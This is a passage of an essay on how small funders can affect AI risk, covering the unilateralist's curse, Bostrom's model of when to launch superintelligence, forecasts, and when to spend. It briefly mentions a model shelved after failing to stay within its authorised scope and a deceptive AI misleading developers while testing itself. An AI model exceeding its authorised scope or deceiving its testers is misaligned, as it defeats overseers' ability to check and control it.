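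Small groups have sometimes persuaded researchers to hold back. In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* that asked researchers to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genetic material from different organisms. Researchers largely complied. At a conference at Asilomar in California the next year, about 140 people agreed on safety rules under which most of the work could resume.

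Eleven people got a whole field to wait, but this is only weak evidence against the asymmetry because the conditions were favourable. They were asking only a small number of laboratories, most of which depended on public money, the delay was short, and hardly anyone stood to lose a fortune by waiting. A more recent warning had similar advantages. In 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Science* against creating mirror bacteria, organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life, because these might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants. Nobody was close to making one, and some of the signatories gave up their own work in that direction. Both cases fit Sandberg's review of bans, in which restraint mostly lasted when few people wanted the technology.

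Frontier AI resembles the DNA case in that only a few organisations can build the most capable models, but these organisations would give up far more by stopping. A voluntary halt across the industry is therefore unlikely, but a small organisation can still aim for restraint that only one company has to agree to. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised scope in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. A funder could pay for better tests of this kind. Such tests wouldn't bind a rival, but a company may act on a bad result because a dangerous product would hurt the company too.

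### The unilateralist's curse

If useful results spread by themselves, harmful ones can too, so a single careless funder can do the damage. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. It arises when several well-meaning people can each act alone in a way that affects everyone. Whoever most overestimates the value of the action is most likely to take it.

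Suppose five funders consider a project that would do harm, such as publishing a method that mainly helps people build dangerous systems, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it good. The chance that all five judge it correctly is 0.9^5, or about 59%, so the chance that at least one funds it is about 41%. With ten funders it is 65%, even though each of them is fairly careful. The same arithmetic applies to the five developers, any one of whom could break an agreement to stop.

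Real funders' mistakes aren't independent, because funders often ask the same experts. If they always agreed, the chance of a mistake would stay at 10% no matter how many funders there were. But they would also all miss the same good projects, so agreeing wouldn't help much.

One remedy is to require agreement between funders, though this also makes it harder for good but unusual projects to get funded. In this example, where the probabilities are again invented, each funder has a 10% chance of approving the harmful project and a 30% chance of recognising an unusual good one.

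| Rule | Harmful project goes ahead | Unusual good project goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any one funder is enough | 41% | 83% |
| At least three of the five must approve | 0.9% | 16% |
| All five must approve | 0.001% | 0.2% |

A majority rule almost eliminates the harmful project, but it also rejects most of the unusual good ones. ImageNet, which won no federal grants, might never have passed such a vote. The rule therefore makes sense only for projects that could do serious, irreversible harm, such as publishing a dangerous method, which nobody can withdraw once it is public. Funders can act alone on the rest, such as a grant for a training course, because they can stop paying if it turns out badly.

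A less drastic remedy is to ask other funders whether they have considered the project and refused it. Suppose half the projects of some risky type are good and half are harmful, and funders approve each kind at the rates in the table. A funder who likes one of these projects should be 75% confident that it is good. If the funder then learns that the other four considered it and turned it down, that confidence should fall to about 52%. Asking takes only a few emails, but some funders keep refusals confidential, and every other funder could hear about an applicant's one unlucky rejection.

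A funder can also become stricter on its own. To bring the group's risk in the example back down to 10%, each of the five would have to cut its own error rate from 10% to about 2%. Each would then reject more good projects, and would have to trust the others to be equally strict, because four careful funders can do little to prevent a careless fifth from making a mistake.

### The projects nobody remembers

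Yudkowsky's warning that history leaves out failed movements applies to small projects too. ImageNet, DeepMind, OpenAI and RLHF are famous because something large followed them. If 40 comparable projects had started and only these four had changed the field, one in ten would have succeeded. With 1,000 projects, the rate would be one in 250. If each project cost $1 million, a figure chosen only for illustration, each success would cost $10 million in the first case and $250 million in the second. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth, because failed projects seldom leave much of a record.

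ImageNet's 2011 competition attracted fewer entries than its first, and Fei-Fei Li began to wonder whether the project had failed. She was reluctant to hold a third competition. If she had cancelled it, people might now remember the same dataset, if at all, as an expensive mistake by a young professor who ignored her mentor's advice.

The people involved are also the main source for what happened, and they tend to remember the parts that make a good story. Hassabis's year of preparation and his talk about chess may well have won Thiel over. But newspapers don't interview the many founders who must have prepared just as carefully to meet an investor and failed to raise any money.

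The same bias affects the evidence about which direction small organisations have pushed AI. All four historical cases probably sped AI up, at least a little, and three of them involved people who worried about AI. These cases don't show that small organisations can only accelerate AI, because projects that do so are easier to see. They leave a product or a company behind, while a project that prevents an accident leaves nothing visible. A researcher who quietly persuaded a laboratory not to publish something dangerous in 2019 may have done more good than anyone named here, but she would be missing from the history for the same reason as the failures.

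A foundation that has made AI grants for ten years could correct some of this by drawing fifty of its early grants at random, finding out what came of each, and asking people outside the project what would have happened without it. This would take one person perhaps a few months. The outsiders' answers would still be guesses, but they would cover projects chosen before anyone knew how they would turn out.

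## How timelines affect the value of delay and the best time to spend

The best-known small projects in AI mostly changed the timing of events by months or perhaps a few years. Whether such a change helps depends on how people use the time.

Suppose superhuman AI has a 20% chance of killing everyone, a figure invented for illustration, and its arrival is delayed by a year. If nobody does useful safety work, the risk is still 20% when the year ends. Meanwhile, about 62 million people have died of other causes, and a superhuman AI that went well might have saved many of them. If researchers use the year to cut the risk by a tenth, to 18%, the lower risk saves 160 million lives in expectation out of a population of 8 billion. Even if AI could have prevented all 62 million deaths, the delay would save more lives than it lost if safety work removed more than about 3% of the risk that year.

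### Bostrom's model of when to launch

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, analyses this trade-off for people alive today and deliberately leaves out future generations. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. The patient may do better to wait for a more skilful surgeon, but could die while waiting.

He assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average, and that if superintelligence goes well, medicine will keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice is between launching superintelligence now and never launching it, launching raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%, since a 3% chance of 1,400 years is worth about 40 years. The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure.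 If superintelligence adds only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk falls to 33%.

The next version of the model lets people wait while safety improves. It has four quantities:

- *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before launch, 1/40 or 2.5%.
- *m*₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400 or about 0.07%.
- *p* is the chance that a launch today would kill everyone.
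- *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces *p*. If the risk falls by 10% a year, *r* is about 0.105.

Waiting a little longer lowers the risk at a rate of *r* × *p*. It also exposes people to the death rate *m*₀, which costs them a long future only if the launch would have succeeded, so the loss is *m*₀ × (1 − *p*). People also live through the extra time, which adds the small term *m*₁. Setting gains equal to losses shows that the best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to:

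*p* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *r*)

If progress cuts the risk by 10% a year, the best policy is to launch once the risk falls to 18.6%. That takes eight months if the risk starts at 20%, and a little over nine years if it starts at 50%. If the risk starts at 5%, the best policy is to launch at once.

Some of the delays in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* are:

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk starts at 5% | Starts at 20% | Starts at 50% | Starts at 80% |
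|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The best delay is short when safety improves very quickly, because the work is soon done, and often when it improves very slowly, because waiting achieves little. But some of these results change greatly under different assumptions. With a starting risk of 50% and 1% progress a year, the best delay in the table is zero. If people care 3% less about each later year of life, it becomes 29 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good as life now, the best delay is zero again.

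Bostrom also considers a version in which safety improves at different speeds before and after AGI is built. Beforehand, researchers can study only weaker systems. Once AGI exists, they can test it and use it to help with the research, so he assumes a burst of progress that later fades. In one scenario, AGI is five years away and risk falls by 10% a year until then. The best pause between building AGI and releasing it is about four months if the starting risk is 20%, 1.3 years if it is 50%, and three years if it is 80%. If people could also choose how fast to reach AGI, those who start from a 20% risk should get there sooner, then pause before releasing it.

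### Objections to the model

The basic model overstates the cost of a short delay. If 2.5% of people died every year, that would be 200 million deaths, more than three times the actual number. Bostrom gets 2.5% by spreading 40 years of remaining life evenly, but most people alive today are not old and will die decades from now. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day implies a rate of about 0.8%. Putting that into his formula, with a 20% starting risk and 10% progress a year, changes the best delay from eight months to about eleven years. (This is an illustrative calculation and not one of Bostrom's. The true figure would be a little lower, because the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age.)

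The most serious objection is that the model leaves out everyone who hasn't been born yet. Deaths during a delay are terrible for those who die, but humanity continues, whereas extinction would end it. Häggström makes this criticism in *Full speed ahead!* and finds the omission especially strange from Bostrom, whose earlier work helped found the view that future generations matter enormously.

Suppose we change the model so that the funder cares only about whether humanity survives, and other dangers have a 0.1% chance of ending it each year (another invented figure). The best time to launch is then when the risk from AI has fallen to 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 10.5), or about 0.9%. If that risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, this takes 29 years. With Bostrom's original death rate, even a funder who values all future generations together only as much as the people alive today should wait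 about seven years instead of eight months.

In the comments under his paper, Bostrom told critics that he wouldn't endorse the narrow view all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, and so worth working out separately. Others defend it more strongly. One commenter pointed to falling birth rates, and to a survey in which people did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the simplest way. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* argues for applying the standard tools of other policy questions to AI, rather than a special framework. But another commenter objected that the same reasoning would have led earlier generations to gamble everything on a tenuous chance of immortality, and we might not be here.

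Häggström also objects that nobody has asked the people whose lives are at stake. A patient deciding on surgery, by contrast, risks only their own life and can refuse. Häggström thinks at least a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone takes such a risk, and doubts the average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000.

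The paper gives a funder little reason to speed up AI, unless the funder counts only people alive today. But it gives good reasons to care about how quickly safety improves, and to think that extra time may be most useful just after AGI exists.

### An extra year or two

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asks AI companies to improve their models more slowly and use the time wisely. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he believes "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk, provided people used it to advance alignment.

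Whether two years is enough depends on *r*. If risk falls by 10% a year, two years take it from 20% to about 16%, a modest reduction. To halve the risk in two years, safety work has to remove 29% of it each year. Bostrom's scenarios assume progress this fast for the first 16 months after AGI exists, enough to remove nearly half the risk, but he chose these rates as illustrations and had no measurements to base them on.

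Amodei wants much of the extra time to come before that point. He thinks current models are already an almost endless source of insight into what can go wrong, whereas Bostrom expects researchers to learn most from the system that will matter. If the first superhuman AI closely resembles today's models, an extra year now could be almost as useful as one later. If it works differently, researchers may spend the year fixing problems it doesn't have.

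Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that a year or two of slowdown is far too little, and that making the risk very small would take many years. The United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He wants AI research to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious. Bostrom's model doesn't help settle this, because Lifland and Amodei mainly disagree about *r*, which the model takes as an input.

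A small funder can't give the world an extra year, but it can affect what researchers achieve in one. If a pause of a year happens anyway, and better preparation raises safety progress from 10% to 12%, the risk falls from 20% to 17.6% instead of 18%. Without the preparation, the pause would have to last about eleven weeks longer to achieve the same. (These rates are illustrative, and one small grant wouldn't raise progress by anything like a fifth.)

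Paying people to campaign for a pause is riskier, and Bostrom lists many ways it could backfire. People may decide that an early pause was pointless and refuse a later one that would have helped more. If campaigners predict disaster and nothing happens, governments may ignore their next warning. AI could also advance suddenly when the pause ends if chips keep improving during it. Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses up its own lead, because it needs no new enforcement system and ends when a rival catches up. But he notes that such leads are currently only a few months.

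### Current forecasts

A funder also has to decide which dates to plan for, and in 2026 careful forecasters differ by decades.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts when an *Automated Coder* will exist. This is an AI so useful for programming that the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. According to *Q1 2026 timelines update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for this moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. In August, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) reported that the group's timelines had become slightly shorter again, and that the group felt somewhat more confident in them because its model and evidence had improved.

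The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) between 20 April and 11 May 2026, and published the results in June in *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026). The median respondent gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. The survey's definition of AGI is demanding: the AI must be better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Combining the experts' two medians gives very roughly a 40% chance that the panel will agree by 2050.

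These forecasts are partly about different milestones, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap between them. An AI could replace every programmer at a company and still be a poor lawyer, and neither an Automated Coder nor AGI is quite the same as transformative AI. But many people who expect an Automated Coder in 2028 also expect it to speed up AI research and lead to AGI within a few years. A panel that puts AGI around 2050 presumably expects slower progress.

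The long-range forecasting record gives a funder little reason to ignore either the group that expects AI around 2028 or the group that expects it around 2050. A funder who thinks each has a fair chance of being right should expect AI to arrive either quite soon or much later, so it would be a mistake to average the two dates and plan for 2039. A grant that pays off only around 2039 could be too late if AI arrives in 2028, while if it arrives in 2050, someone else could have time to do the same work.

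### Weighting scenarios by leverage

A better approach is to consider early and late arrival separately and weight each by its probability multiplied by the leverage a grant has there. Suppose there is a 30% chance that transformative AI arrives early and a 70% chance that it arrives late. If a grant's leverage is 1 in the early scenario and 0.2 in the late one, early arrival has a weight of 0.3 × 1 = 0.3, and late arrival has a weight of 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. The early scenario then has 68% of the total weight, although it is less likely. But if the grant's leverage in the early scenario is only 0.1, that scenario's share falls to 18%. (All these numbers are invented.)

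A small funder's leverage could be higher if AI arrives early, because few other people will have had time to work on the problem. If it arrives late, future researchers will have more money, better models to study and a clearer idea of what is dangerous, and they may repeat or replace anything the funder pays for today.

On the other hand, leverage could be very low if AI arrives early, because most projects take too long. A company may have already settled its training methods, and a laboratory that needs three years to hire staff and build trust can't help with a system that arrives in two. The effects of small grants can also grow if AI arrives late. A student who gets a scholarship in 2026 might be running a research group in 2036.

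Which argument is right depends on the grant, so a funder doesn't need one answer for its whole budget. Here are two imaginary grants of equal cost:

| Grant | Leverage if AI arrives early | Leverage if it arrives late | Expected leverage with a 30% chance of early arrival | With a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team that tests current models | 1 | 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| Five-year programme for students | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.28 |

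The testing team is the better choice as long as the chance of early arrival is above 24%. Debating timelines is useful to the funder's board only when it would change what they fund. Two board members could put the chance of early arrival at 30% and 80%, for example, and still agree on the grant.

### When to spend

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Toby Ord, a philosopher then at Oxford, thought the main reason to wait was nearsightedness. The further away a danger is, the less people know about what form it will take, and the more of their work on it will turn out to be irrelevant. Theorems about hand-designed AI that mathematicians might have proved in 2014 are an example of such work.

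But Ord thought some work is better done early. Changing a field's direction is easier before it has grown. People who acquire skills early have longer to use them, and people who join early can recruit others. Some research also has serial depth, meaning each step has to wait for the one before it, so hiring ten times as many researchers later won't finish it ten times faster. He concluded that the next decade should go mostly to setting direction, building skills and growing the field, with more direct research on particular risks in the decades after that.

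The decade he had in mind ended in 2024. If AI that can replace programmers is two years away, the danger is close enough for researchers to see much of what it will look like, so nearsightedness is now a much weaker reason to delay direct work. Recruiting students who will recruit other students also has less time to produce results.

In *Allocating Risk Mitigation Across Time* (2015), Cotton-Barratt argued that people were probably investing too little in preparing for AI to come soon, even though he considered this relatively unlikely. If AI comes early, only work done in the next few years can help, whereas if it comes late, there will be more time and more people to work on it.

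Suppose, again with invented figures, that the field will have spent $2 billion in total if AI arrives early and $20 billion if it arrives late. Under the logarithmic rule for diminishing returns, an extra dollar is then worth ten times as much in the early scenario. Even with only a 10% chance of early arrival, that scenario accounts for slightly more than half of the dollar's expected value. The argument assumes that a dollar spent now can still be useful if AI arrives early. It also gives less reason to focus on early arrival now that many forecasters consider it likely, since most funders are already preparing for it.

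Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer modeled the whole spending schedule in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (2022). They treated the field's funders as one group whose money earns a return. Each year the group can save, pay for research, or pay for influence over AI developers. Research and influence accumulate with diminishing returns, and they lose value as knowledge goes out of date and contacts change jobs. AGI arrives at an uncertain date, and the chance that it goes well depends on how much research and influence the group has by then. A computer searches for the spending schedule that maximizes this chance.

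One analysis tentatively concluded that funders should together spend at least 5% of their capital on AI risk each year, and in some cases up to 35%. It estimated that they were spending at most 3%. These percentages apply to all funders combined, so a small funder can't simply copy them. If the others are saving too much, it should spend faster than the group's ideal rate, and if they are spending too fast, it can save more.

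For one funder, a simple comparison captures much of the same reasoning. The value of holding a dollar for a year, compared with spending it now, is roughly:

(1 + return on savings) × (1 − chance that AI arrives during the year) × (1 + improvement in what a dollar can buy)

With a 5% return and a 3% chance of arrival, the first two terms multiply to 1.02, so waiting is slightly better even if the funder learns nothing. If the chance of arrival rises to 15%, they multiply to 0.89, and grants would have to improve by 12% in a year to make waiting worthwhile. Shorter timelines since 2022 have strengthened Cook and Corlouer's case for spending faster. But a funder that learns quickly from a year of work could easily improve its grants by more than 12%, so shorter timelines don't justify funding whatever is available.

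### New money from AI companies

The last term in that comparison also depends on other donors, and there may soon be many more of them. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, that its staff had pledged shares worth billions of dollars, and that the company had promised to match the staff's donations. OpenAI's non-profit foundation announced in October 2025 that it would commit $25 billion to health and to making society more resilient to AI, which is 5,000 times the annual budget of a funder with $5 million a year.

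Not all of this will reach AI safety. Curing diseases is one of the OpenAI foundation's two aims, and Anthropic's staff may give to anything from malaria nets to animal welfare. Shares can also lose value, and people usually can't sell shares in a private company whenever they like. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public. Much of its staff's money may not be available until after that.

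Still, even a small part of the new money could change the field. Under the logarithmic rule, if new donors double the total resources in an area, the next dollar there is worth half as much. A small funder therefore has a good reason to spend before the new money arrives, especially on things that would help others spend it well. An organisation with three staff can't use a $20 million donation, but it might be able to in two years if a small grant pays for a manager and a finance officer now. Training people to assess grants would also help, because billions of dollars will be hard to spend carefully if only a few dozen people know the subject.

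Once the new donors' money arrives, the small funder can concentrate on work that those donors are poorly placed to fund. Suppose a group investigates an accident at Anthropic and clears the company of blame. If most of the group's income comes from people who own Anthropic shares, few outsiders will be convinced. A $500,000 grant from somebody with no stake in the company may be worth much more to the group than the same amount from the company's staff.

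The new money also depends on how fast AI advances. If progress is rapid, the companies' shares will probably be worth a lot, and donors will have more to give but less time to give it. If progress stalls, donations may stall too. A small funder that saves for the slow scenario could be one of the few still able to pay for the work, which is one of the better arguments for holding some money back.

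### When AI can do the research

The other recent change is that AI systems can do some of the research themselves. If they become much better at it, a project that costs $200,000 in salaries today might cost a fraction of that in computing in 2028, which would be a strong reason to wait.

The saving is smaller if people still have to check the results. Suppose 80% of a project's cost is programming and running experiments, and 20% is choosing the question and judging the answer. If AI makes the first part ten times cheaper and leaves the second part alone, the cost falls to 28% of what it was. With a 15% chance each year that transformative AI arrives, there is a 72% chance that the funder can still use the result in two years. A dollar saved for this project is then worth about 2.6 times as much as a dollar spent now. But if judgment makes up half the cost, it is worth only about 1.3 times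 as much. (These figures are illustrative too, and ignore any return on savings.)

Judgment currently seems to be the harder part to automate, as METR and Redwood found when AI agents helped them investigate the Hugging Face attack. Bad judgment is more dangerous in safety research than in most fields, because a company may trust a method that only appears to work and release a system it should have withheld. A deceptive AI would also have ample opportunity to mislead its developers if it helped test itself or its successor.

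The burst of progress that Bostrom describes after AGI depends partly on AI helping with safety research. Lifland calls the companies' plans for this nebulous, and doubts that we are a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with such help. The same systems can also speed up research that makes AI more capable. If they make both kinds of research ten times faster, safety researchers get ten times as much done each year but may have only a tenth as many years to do it.

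A funder who expects AI to do most of the research should pay now for ways to check it, such as tests with known answers, collections of past mistakes that an AI doing research should catch, and people experienced enough to notice when a confidently written report is wrong. These take time to develop, and they become more valuable as research by AI gets cheaper.

### What to fund now and what to leave until later

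Projects with long lead times lose the most from waiting. If training someone to investigate dangerous AI behaviour takes two years and the critical period begins in three, a grant made this year allows one year of useful work before that period, while a one-year delay leaves no time for it.

Rules, such as the terms on which AI companies admit outside evaluators, are also much cheaper to influence while people are still writing them. In November 2026, Amodei proposed principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. A funder could pay two lawyers for six months to draft better terms for evaluators. Once companies and governments settle on weaker terms, a campaign to change them could cost ten times as much and might fail.

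Some evidence disappears if nobody collects it. Companies withdraw old models, so a researcher who wants to know in 2029 whether deception became more common across model generations will need records of how the 2026 models behaved. Saving those records now costs little, and recreating them later may be impossible.

Routine experiments can more often wait. If a study needs 10,000 test conversations and a lot of programming, AI will probably do most of it more cheaply in a year or two. A detailed study of one model's quirks may be out of date before it is published, and waiting would let researchers choose a model that people still use. Theoretical work on designs that nobody has built has the problem Ord called nearsightedness, although it should start early if it involves many steps that must be done in order.

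A funder may also want to hold some money for emergencies. Another investigation like the one at OpenAI might need $300,000 within a week to hire more people or keep a team together. A reserve would cover that, as long as the funder had already decided who could approve the payment and which teams it trusted.
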